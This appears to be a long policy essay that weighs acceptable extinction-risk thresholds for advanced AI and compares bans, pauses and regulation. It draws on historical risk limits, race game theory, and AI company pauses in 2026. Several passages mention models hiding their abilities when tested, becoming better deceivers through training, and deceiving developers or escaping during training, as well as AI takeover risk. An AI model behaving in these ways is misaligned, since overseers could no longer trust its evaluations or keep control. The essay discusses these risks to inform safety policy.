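During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, decided not to proceed if the chance was more than about 3 in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported this in 1959 after talking to him, and he never disputed it. But Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, saying that ignition was impossible.

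Compton did weigh the benefits, telling Buck that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. AI Impacts calculates that his limit equaled about 7,000 deaths on average in a world of 2.3 billion people. A 10 percent chance of extinction from AI is about 33,000 times Compton's limit, and a 30 percent chance is 100,000 times his limit.

Compton's number is a weak precedent because one man chose it in secret. But physicists later applied similar standards to an experiment whose expected benefits were only scientific. In 1999 people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create exotic matter that would destroy the Earth. A group at the European laboratory CERN calculated that the chance was at most 2 in 100 million and called this a safe limit.

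The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this would still mean 120 deaths on average over the collider's ten years, and that nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. Using existing radiation limits, he proposed keeping the risk of extinction below 1 in a quadrillion a year, or far lower if future generations count. He also thought that experts with no stake in an experiment should agree on the limit well before anyone wants to run it.

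The collider estimate of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound based on evidence such as the survival of the stars, which cosmic rays have always bombarded. The physicists could show that the true risk was tiny, so the choice of risk limit hardly mattered. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment to help them bound the risk.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has proposed a much higher limit for AI. He uses the term "Faust parameter" for the greatest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and says his own might be as high as 2 percent. He argues that humanity faces other dangers anyway and that AI might save it from them. A 2 percent risk of extinction is equivalent to about 160 million deaths on average. That limit is extremely permissive by the standards of any industry, but a risk of 10 to 30 percent is still 5 to 15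 times as high.

### Proposed thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as help a terrorist make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is based on the probability and size of the harm.

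Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and risk, which is what people care about, is very hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mostly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Ten groups a year attempt one, and each must get through five stages, from the idea to the release, with a 10 percent chance of success at each stage. Each group therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. If the model raises the chance at one stage from 10 to 20 percent, each group's overall chance doubles, and the yearly chance that any of the ten succeeds rises by about 1 in 10,000, which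 is the regulator's limit. The capability threshold would be the point at which tests show that the model provides that much help.

This is a simple form of probabilistic risk assessment, and it depends on the attackers having to succeed at every stage. Misalignment is harder to analyse this way because nobody knows how many stages a misaligned system would have to go through, and the system might look for a way around them. The number of stages an analyst chooses can also greatly change the result, as Harms argued about estimates of catastrophe.

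Koessler and colleagues think unreliable estimates are the main reason not to let a risk threshold decide a case automatically. They also worry that companies would produce artificially low estimates to pass. They suggest that crossing a threshold might instead require a company to notify its board or a regulator, which could then veto the project. The NRC similarly treats its safety goals as one consideration among several.

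At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to state when a severe risk would be intolerable, which they could define by estimated risk or by capability. By June, when Koessler and colleagues were writing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but no company appeared to have a clear numerical limit on the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do. The MIRI essay later complained that, as far as its author knew, no major AI company had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remained after its safety measures.

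Capability thresholds work only if tests reveal what a model can do. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the companies' tests can't do this for advanced models. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model might also notice that it is being tested and hide its abilities. Because of this possibility, developers can trust the tests only if they already know that the model is not deceptive, which is one of the things they need to find out.

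Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. The MIRI essay warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can also train it to deceive better, turning an evident failure into a hidden one.

### Consent and irreversibility

Some people think developers shouldn't gamble with everyone's lives even if the expected value is positive. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes, but it has a 1 percent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint, because they don't know the probability, they put far more lives at stake, and they haven't asked permission.

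The example is persuasive partly because there is so little to gain from the jump. A passenger bleeding to death on the way to hospital might tell the driver to jump, which is closer to Bostrom's analogy of risky surgery for a fatal condition. But the passenger would still be the one to decide.

Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but if every person on Earth could veto a project that affected them, no large project would ever proceed. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says this has not happened.

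Consent and a risk threshold can conflict. NASA's astronauts accept a danger that no regulator would let a power plant impose on its neighbours. An informed majority might likewise vote for a 5 percent risk of extinction in the hope of a cure for ageing. That vote would impose the risk on the minority, on children and on people in countries that had no vote. But a majority that voted for a long ban would deny the chance of a cure to people who died before it ended, so neither side can claim everyone's consent. The argument from consent is strongest against the present situation, in which a few companies decide for everyone else.

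Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution, because governments cannot learn from the first serious accident if it kills everyone. Behrens and Özcan note that governments often introduce strict safety rules only after a disaster. The United States, for example, set safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. The NRC set its goals after the Three Mile Island accident.

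Cappelen and colleagues think a serious but survivable accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on AI. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that some dangers may not produce such an accident. Banks can become more fragile for years before a financial crisis without any visible failure, and the same could happen to societies as they come to depend on AI. She also argues that a regulator who allowed lax safety in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims as a mere means to save others.

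### Precaution, and the risk of doing nothing

Vredenburgh describes the precautionary principle roughly as a rule against choosing any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle seems to favour a ban on superintelligence, but she argues that this depends on how many decisions a government judges together. If it judges each release separately, each new model may add very little risk, and no single release takes the total over a clear line. The principle might then even favour going ahead, since each model brings benefits. If the government judges all the releases together, the principle supports caution.

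For example, if each of 100 releases carried a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18 percent. A rule that blocked any release with a risk above 1 percent would allow all of them. Häggström makes the same point about Aaronson's 2 percent. If developers accepted that risk for every new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have dealt with climate change. But engineers already deal with her problem by setting a limit on the total risk and dividing it. Aviation, for example, gives each of 100 types of failure a hundredth of the total. The NRC's advisers supported a principle that no single issue should use up more than about 10 percent of a safety goal. If a government wanted to keep the risk from 100 AI releases below 1 percent, it could allow each one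 about 0.01 percent. A single authority would have to decide for every developer, because otherwise each could claim the whole 1 percent. It would also need estimates precise enough to tell a risk of 0.01 percent from one of 0.1 percent, which nobody can produce at present.

The main reply to any fixed limit is the one Carlsmith makes to very strict conditions for resuming development, which is that waiting has risks too. The following figures use the same assumptions as the earlier examples that count future generations, with a starting risk of 20 percent, research that reduces it by 10 percent a year, and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year:

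| Risk allowed at launch | Wait | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no limit) | None | 20% |
| 2% (Aaronson) | 22 years | 4.1% |
| 0.94% (the best possible) | 29 years | 3.8% |
| 0.0003% (Compton) | 105 years | 10% |

Aaronson's limit gives nearly the best result, though it looks reckless compared with the limits for reactors and aircraft. Compton's limit gives a much worse result, but still a better one than launching immediately. If the starting risk were 10 percent, Compton's limit would mean waiting 99 years to reduce the total risk to only 9.4 percent. These figures are based only on the survival of civilisation, so the best limit is higher if people alive today also count.

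Compton could set a very strict limit because he thought humanity would survive the alternative, even a Nazi victory. The NRC can set one because a town without a reactor gets its power from another source. But by comparing nuclear power with coal, the NRC recognises that doing without reactors also leads to deaths. The same approach to AI would compare launching a superintelligence now with launching it later, and a risk of 10 to 30 percent would fail that test as long as research was making reasonable progress.

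### A ban or a duty to show safety

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products are safe enough. In AI, they found that companies mostly decide for themselves and that government oversight relies on voluntary commitments. None of the four industries is banned, so the analogy most directly supports regulated development, in which a company must make a convincing safety case before it proceeds. Häggström agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof.

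If the risk is 10 to 30 percent, such a duty to show safety would for now have the same effect as a ban on superintelligence. A developer who expects an 80 percent chance of success has not shown safety by the standards of any industry in the table. The duty would stop working as a ban as soon as somebody met it. Russell describes the Statement on Superintelligence in a similar way.

The MIRI treaty and a regulator modelled on the NRC differ in how they would treat less powerful systems. Under the treaty, nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, however safe it seemed. The regulator would let developers build anything they could show to be safe. The treaty's designers chose a low ceiling because they think nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous system, and the industrial limits provide no evidence on whether that is true.

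A nuclear operator needs a licence before construction starts, but Häggström asks AI developers for proof of safety only before deployment. That may be too late for a system that could deceive its developers or escape during training. To prove safety before training, developers would need to predict what a model will be able to do, which the MIRI essay calls "borderline impossible". A strict requirement at that stage might block many harmless models, which is close to Ball's objection to an "until proven safe" rule.

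Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues conclude that numerical limits should only inform decisions. According to the MIRI essay, mature industries do not begin an operation if they cannot guarantee its safety to the required standard. The NRC's practice partly supports both views. The agency doesn't let uncertain estimates decide whether a plant gets a licence, but it can do this because it has engineering rules it trusts. If researchers had equally trustworthy rules for aligning advanced AI, Koessler and colleagues' approach would be enough. Scher and colleagues think no such rules exist, and someone with a moderate estimate of the risk may agree that nobody has demonstrated any.

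In 1974, biologists faced a danger that they couldn't quantify. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create deadly new germs. Scientists obeyed the moratorium even though many disagreed with it. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California let most of the work resume under strict rules but kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. Officials relaxed many of the rules over the following decades as the research proved mostly safe. Berg later said that the committee had overestimated the risk but had been right to be careful with so little data.

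This is probably the best precedent for a short ban that leads to regulation. But the biologists could relax their rules gradually because each safe experiment was evidence about the next one. Safe experiments with weaker AI systems would be evidence about a superintelligence only if it behaved like them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it would not.

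## What a ban, a pause and regulation would each do to the risk

The biologists' moratorium worked because the scientists who could have broken it chose to follow it. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind governments that distrust one another, and each might hope to gain a lot by continuing while the others stopped. Carlsmith's idealised slowdown assumes that all developers stop and start together, so it leaves this problem out. In practice, the effect of any policy on the risk depends on whether rivals comply and what happens if they later change their minds.

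### Whether rivals would rather race

People often compare the race to superintelligence to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players would be better off cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other no matter what the other does. If the comparison were right, no government would stick to a halt unless forced to.

Carlsmith thinks the comparison makes the problem look harder than it is. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If a country builds it first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance that the country leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and the rival leads the world if humanity survives. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10 percent, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the other two.

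To see what a government should do, suppose it scores a world led by its rival as 0, a world it leads as 1, a mixed one as 0.5 and extinction as −1. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These scores are not Carlsmith's, but with his probabilities they give the following averages for the government:

| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
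| The government holds back | 0.35 | −0.6 |
| The government rushes | 0 | −0.3 |

The government does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each would rather have the stag, but will hunt it only if he trusts the other not to run off after a hare. Both holding back and both rushing are stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do. Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will cheat, and acts accordingly, may bring the cheating about. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race in the same way, calling it a "trust dilemma".

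If alignment could fail in one country and succeed in the other, a second racer would add a danger of its own, so staying out might be a government's only sensible choice even after its rival had started racing. But Carlsmith also describes a worse case than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a leader who thinks misalignment is a fantasy would rush whatever anyone else did and wouldn't want a mutual halt.

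### Whether a 20 percent risk is enough to deter

Yudkowsky and Soares expect countries to keep to a ban because their leaders want to live. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has never used them on its enemies. They concede that if AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, some state "might be reckless enough to try it", but they say the real odds are nothing like this. Readers who put the risk at 20 percent can't give that answer, so they need to know how much more a 20 percent risk would deter states than a 5 percent risk.

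Suppose the rival is holding back and a mutual halt would cut the risk in half. The next table shows how bad a government must think extinction is before it prefers to hold back too. As before, the government scores a rival's victory 0 and its own victory 1.

| Risk if the government rushes | Risk after a mutual halt | Extinction must score below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | −18.5 |
| 10% | 5% | −8.5 |
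| 20% | 10% | −3.5 |
| 30% | 15% | −1.8 |
| 50% | 25% | −0.5 |

At a 20 percent risk, the government holds back if it considers the drop from a rival's victory to extinction more than 3.5 times as large as the drop from its own victory to a rival's. At 5 percent, the ratio has to exceed 18.5. Most citizens would presumably meet the first condition easily, and quite possibly the second, because they would still be alive in a world their rival led. But a dictator who expects to lose his power, and perhaps his life, if a rival wins might rate that outcome almost as low as extinction. He would then rush even at 30 percent, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for him. So a moderate risk makes restraint much easier to sustain than a 5 percent risk does, but it cannot guarantee that every government will prefer restraint.

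*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model of the same choice. Each of two states either pauses, which the model treats as perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how much harm an uncontrolled one would do. If the harm would be great enough, both states pause. If it would be small, both race, especially if they are almost level. In between, they may face a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if it expects the other to, or the leader may pause while the state behind races for a small chance to overtake it.

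The model by Roussel and colleagues supports the claim that a halt can serve each state's own interest when the risk of catastrophe is moderate. It doesn't establish that a halt would do so now, because that depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, which nobody has measured. The researchers cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that concern is rising, including a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But polls of the public are weak evidence of what heads of government believe. The model's assumption that pausing is perfectly safe also favours a halt. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

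China, the main rival of the United States, may not be racing. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence but want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race so far, and that if it draws Beijing into one, the United States could lose, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or let AI itself win. Chinese companies may have different aims from the state, though. The month before the Statement on Superintelligence came out, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

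A race could lead to war even if superintelligence would not give its owner unbeatable power, because it is enough for a rival to believe that it would, as Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would never use such power to threaten their survival, and find two difficulties. A country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face few once it has become far stronger. And the officials who make a promise may not be in office when it matters. A halt avoids the first difficulty while it lasts, because nobody gets the power, but it does not avoid the second, because a new government can withdraw from a treaty.

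Yudkowsky and Soares would deter such withdrawals with force. They think hardly any leader would try to build superintelligence if the United States, China, Russia and a few other powers made clear they would treat any attempt as a threat to their own lives. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But a threat of war is more believable from a government that thinks a rival's project has a 90 percent chance of killing its people than from one that thinks the chance is 20 percent, particularly if the rival has nuclear weapons.

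### What wears a halt down

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

A halt becomes less effective over time partly because algorithms keep improving, which worries the MIRI treaty's designers. The 2024 estimate they cite, which Carlsmith also uses, implies that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that has stopped after 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need about four and a half years.

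That rate may be out of date, and its original margin of error was wide, from 5 to 14 months. AI systems have since taken over more of AI research, which Carlsmith expects could speed up progress. A halt would tend to slow it, because fewer people would work on the problem and they would have less computing power for experiments. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so the table gives the time to catch up if progress runs at the old pace, twice as fast, or half as fast.

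| Time for the required computation to halve | With 10% of the leader's computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 16 months | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |

These are the earliest dates at which a secret project could move past the point where everyone else had stopped, which is not the same as building superintelligence. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Another such jump during a halt might come with little warning.

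Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the treaty's ban on such research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Carlsmith is more doubtful. He thinks the United States could probably spot a large new data centre in China, but would find it much harder to rule out a small state-run team working on algorithms. He compares this to the treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge weapons programme because nobody had an effective way to check. If each side suspects the other of secret research, each has a reason to do some of its own. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous systems for a few years, and possibly a fair amount longer, but that algorithms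 are so hard to police that a halt lasting decades might fail.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls on the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, gives 2040 as the date when superintelligence would arrive. The plan combines a treaty with regulated development and stops well short of a ban.

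*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or getting significantly worse within ten years. Another colleague thinks a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. The co-author sees around a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on course to. All three want the deal to happen, so they are less likely to be exaggerating its weaknesses.

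*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with a more pessimistic critic, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. They discuss how long a pause could last, and antra expects that governments could stop the training of new models for at most three or four years before somebody cheated. In antra's view, any serious threat of regulation would also push untracked chips onto the black market. The figures are guesses, but one of the reasons behind them is good. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which deters only people who know about it, an AI system is useful to an owner who keeps it secret.

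A halt also needs a way to end, and Carlsmith thinks that could be one of the hardest parts. Within a country, a company can show a regulator its safety case, including trade secrets, and trust the regulator not to pass them on. An international body would have Chinese and American inspectors, and each government would expect the other's inspectors to take its secrets home, where they would help any hidden project. If the countries instead share everything, the leading country gives up its lead.

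The AI Futures Project would accept that drawback and publish nearly all training code and algorithms. The co-author estimates that secret projects could then use about 38 percent of all progress, compared with 7 percent under the tightest secrecy, but that outsiders would see 90 percent of safety-relevant information instead of none. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* would instead let only vetted people learn the methods and treat leaks as serious crimes, because he sees slowing research as the main purpose.

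A halt that collapses may leave things worse than before. If factories keep making chips, developers who go back to racing will have far more computing power than when they stopped, which the co-author calls "dry tinder". To prevent this, the plan would put new American data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each side would destroy its own machines as it left to keep them from the other.

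### Concentrated power and lost leads

Carlsmith's most pressing worry is that a halt could put too much power in too few hands. Domestic regulation could avoid this, because a regulator could approve AI projects without running them, as the FAA certifies aircraft without building them. But rival states have no neutral regulator over them, so they might merge their work into one international project, or one country might use overwhelming military strength to make the others stop. Checking that nobody in the world was doing forbidden research would also require a level of surveillance he calls "extremely scary".

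Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence and between one and ten people might control it. Carlsmith accepts that a slowdown could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. But he adds that extra time helps with this less reliably than with technical research, because power can keep concentrating during a pause, whereas scientists are unlikely to lose what they know about alignment.

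The United States could also lose its lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules for AI. It says democracies have a large advantage in computing power, although Chinese models are not far behind. Carlsmith notes that an agreement could in principle freeze every country in place. In practice, he expects that democratic countries could lose some or all of their lead if they adopt domestic rules that rivals don't match or share secrets for approval. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the question of who leads makes any agreement hard to reach. A deal that let Chinese companies catch up would be attractive to Beijing but unacceptable in Washington, and one that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment.

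These worries matter more at moderate risk than at the odds Yudkowsky and Soares give. Who builds superintelligence hardly matters if it will almost certainly kill everyone, but it matters a great deal if there is an 80 percent chance that it obeys its owners. Suppose a halt makes it 10 percentage points more likely that an authoritarian state ends up in charge, and such a world is worth a quarter less. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2 percentage points. At a 95 percent risk, it is about a tenth of a point.

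### How often a halt would have to hold

In a simple example with assumed figures, the risk of catastrophe without any policy is 20 percent. If a ten-year halt holds, research reduces the risk to 10 percent, but other dangers add 1 point over the decade, for a total of 11 percent. If the halt fails, the risk is 25 percent because of the extra chips, secret projects and lost time.

If the halt holds with probability q, the risk is 11q + 25(1 − q) percent, which is below 20 percent when q is greater than 5/14, or about 36 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

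| Changed assumption | How likely the halt must be to hold |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Research reduces the risk to 5% | 26% |
| Research reduces the risk to 15% | 56% |
| A failed halt leaves a risk of 22% | 18% |
| A failed halt leaves a risk of 30% | 53% |
| Other dangers add 3 points | 42% |
| People would accept 4 extra points of risk to avoid a ten-year wait | 50% |

The probability of success a halt needs depends far more on how much research achieves and how much harm a failed halt does than on whether the starting risk is 10 or 30 percent. If a successful halt halves the misalignment risk and a failed one raises it by a quarter, whatever the starting risk, the required probability is 38 percent at a starting risk of 10 percent and 35 percent at 30.

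If the halt has an even chance of holding, in line with the estimate for *Plan A*, the average risk is 18 percent, only 2 points lower than without it. The loss from ceding a lead in the earlier example would cancel that reduction. If there were also a 20 percent chance that a secret project would defeat the halt, independently of any open breakdown, the halt would hold 40 percent of the time and the average risk would be 19.4 percent.

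The example is too harsh on halts in that it treats every failure alike. A halt that ended openly after eight years would have given researchers most of the time they wanted. If their progress were steady, misalignment risk would have fallen to about 11.5 percent by then, and the halt's collapse would have to add a lot of risk to bring the total back above 20 percent. The 25 percent figure fits a halt that a secret project defeats early.

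People who work on these plans expect much larger effects. One *Plan A* co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 percent with a crude one that caps everyone's computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and 75 percent with almost no effort. Both start from a risk far above the moderate range, so someone who starts at 20 percent can't expect the same reduction in percentage points. But if the risk fell in the same proportions as in the *Plan A* co-author's estimates, a crude slowdown would reduce a 20 percent risk to 12.5 percent and a well-run one would reduce it to a little over 1 percent. Going from a crude slowdown to a well-run one would then reduce the risk more than going from no slowdown to a crude one.

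### Comparing the policies when the 20 percent is two risks

The example so far treats 20 percent as a single risk. Someone may instead believe that alignment is probably easy but might be very hard. The three policies then differ more, because a pause and a ban respond differently to not knowing which is true. The following inputs are again all stipulated:

- There is a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard, in which case the risk without any policy is 90 percent. Otherwise it is easy, and the risk is 2 percent. The average is 19.6 percent.
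- A ban lasts ten years. If it holds, research cuts the risk in half whether alignment is hard or easy, and other dangers add 1 point. If it fails, the risk is 5 points higher than it would have been without a ban.
- A conditional pause works like the ban but starts only after a warning. If alignment is hard, people see a warning in time half the time. If it is easy, nothing triggers the pause.
- Regulation removes a quarter of the risk in either case and causes no delay.

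If alignment is hard, the risk under a ban is 46 percent when the ban holds and 95 percent when it fails. If alignment is easy, the risk is 2 percent when the ban holds, no better than doing nothing, and 7 percent when it fails. The table gives the average risk for three probabilities that a ban or pause holds. The last two rows combine policies, since regulators could still oversee development after a ban ended or while governments watched for warnings.

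| Policy | Holds 25% of the time | Holds 50% | Holds 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Ban | 21.2% | 17.7% | 14.3% |
| Conditional pause | 18.9% | 17.7% | 16.4% |
| Regulation | 14.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Ban, then regulation | 15.9% | 13.4% | 10.9% |
| Regulation with a conditional pause | 14.2% | 13.3% | 12.3% |

On its own, the ban reduces the risk more than regulation does only if it holds more than about 72 percent of the time, twice the probability it needs to beat doing nothing. The ban and the pause reduce the risk equally if each holds half the time. The pause misses half of the hard cases, but it avoids the damage a failed ban does in the much more common easy ones.

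A ban followed by regulation does better than regulation alone if the ban holds more than about 37 percent of the time, and better than regulation with a pause if it holds more than about 52 percent. This is probably the fairer comparison, because some other policy would have to replace the ban if governments lifted it.

### Changing the assumptions

**The chance that alignment is hard.** If this is 10 percent, the risk without any policy is about 11 percent, and if it is 30 percent, the risk is about 28. These are close to the ends of the moderate range. Suppose that a ban or pause would hold three quarters of the time. Regulation alone is then the best single policy at the low end and the ban is best at the high end, while in the middle they are nearly level:

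| Chance that alignment is hard | No policy | Ban | Conditional pause | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 16.4% | 14.7% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |

**How often people see a warning.** If alignment is hard and people see a warning 90 percent of the time, a pause that holds three quarters of the time leaves an average risk of 13.9 percent, slightly lower than the ban's 14.3. The two risks are equal when people see a warning about 84 percent of the time. If they see one only a quarter of the time, the pause leaves a risk of 18 percent. Scher and colleagues think a late pause would be harder to enforce, because by then more chips will be in circulation and governments may have built secret facilities. They think such facilities probably don't exist today. But a visible warning might frighten governments into keeping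 to a pause they would otherwise have broken.

**Regulation if alignment is hard.** The assumption that regulation removes the same share of the risk whether alignment is easy or hard is generous to regulation, because auditors would have little to check if alignment were hard. Suppose instead that regulation removes half the risk if alignment is easy and a tenth if it is hard. The average risk under regulation is then 17 percent instead of 14.7 percent, and a ban alone reduces the risk more if the ban holds more than 55 percent of the time.

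National regulation may also fail to reach whoever builds superintelligence first. If a rule removed a quarter of the risk at home, but there were a one in three chance that an unregulated rival got there first, at the same risk as with no policy, the rule would cut the overall risk by only a sixth, to 16.3 percent. In antra's view, there is at best an even chance that rules passed after an incident would be good, and poor rules could do lasting damage to alignment research.

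The assumption that matters most for the ban is how much ten years of research can reduce the risk if alignment is hard. Suppose again that the ban holds three quarters of the time. If the research reduces a 90 percent risk only to 80 percent, the ban leaves an average risk of 19.5 percent, little better than doing nothing. If the research reduces it to 20 percent, the ban leaves an average risk of 10.5 percent.

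A ban is useful mainly if alignment is hard, but a ten-year ban may then be too short. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and would make the ban much longer. They want time to make people more intelligent, so that a later generation of researchers can solve a problem they think today's researchers cannot. Carlsmith expects that this plan would probably take more than a decade, which is longer than he thinks a halt can reliably last.

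Carlsmith would rather use a shorter slowdown to have AI systems do alignment research. *Plan A*'s co-author agrees, and thinks a decade of research on less capable systems might be worth less than five years on more capable ones. Research done before the transformer, for example, would have been mostly useless afterwards. A slowdown would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as keeping models' reasoning in words that people can read, and make up the difference with more computing power. Scher and colleagues call a plan to automate the research an "irresponsible gamble". AI systems capable enough to solve the alignment problem may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

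**Whether people find out which case is true.** The ban in these examples lasts ten years whatever researchers learn. Suppose instead that two years of work would show whether alignment is hard, and that governments would then lift the ban if alignment were easy or keep it for another eight years if it were hard. If the ban held while in force, the average risk would be about 11 percent, almost the same as with a fixed ten-year ban. But the expected delay would be 3.6 years, with a four-in-five chance of only two. This would suit someone who puts the risk at 20 percent because they see a small chance that disaster is nearly certain. Both governments would have to believe the answer and lift the ban if it were good, which Germany did not do with its three-month suspension of nuclear power.

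## Pauses by AI companies in 2026

A conditional pause helps only if developers stop when a warning comes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work over safety, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. These episodes are the first substantial evidence of how a conditional pause might go. No law or agreement required them, so each company chose what to stop and when to resume.

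### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the extra safeguards the company must introduce as its models become more capable and dangerous. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if its safeguards fell behind (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

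The change follows the same logic as the race between states, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival reach superintelligence first. But the new condition removes the duty to pause when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Even a leader's duty could lapse quickly, since Greenblatt estimates that a leading company is only two to nine months ahead.

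In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This remaining promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the old pledge depended on whether adequate safeguards existed, which outsiders could at least try to check.

### What stopped, and for how long

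Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI described its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News reports cover OpenAI's September halt and the delay Anthropic announced in November.

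| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Basis for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty practice tasks entering training faster than staff could check them | Changes to the practice tasks | About a month | Rebuilt review process |
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
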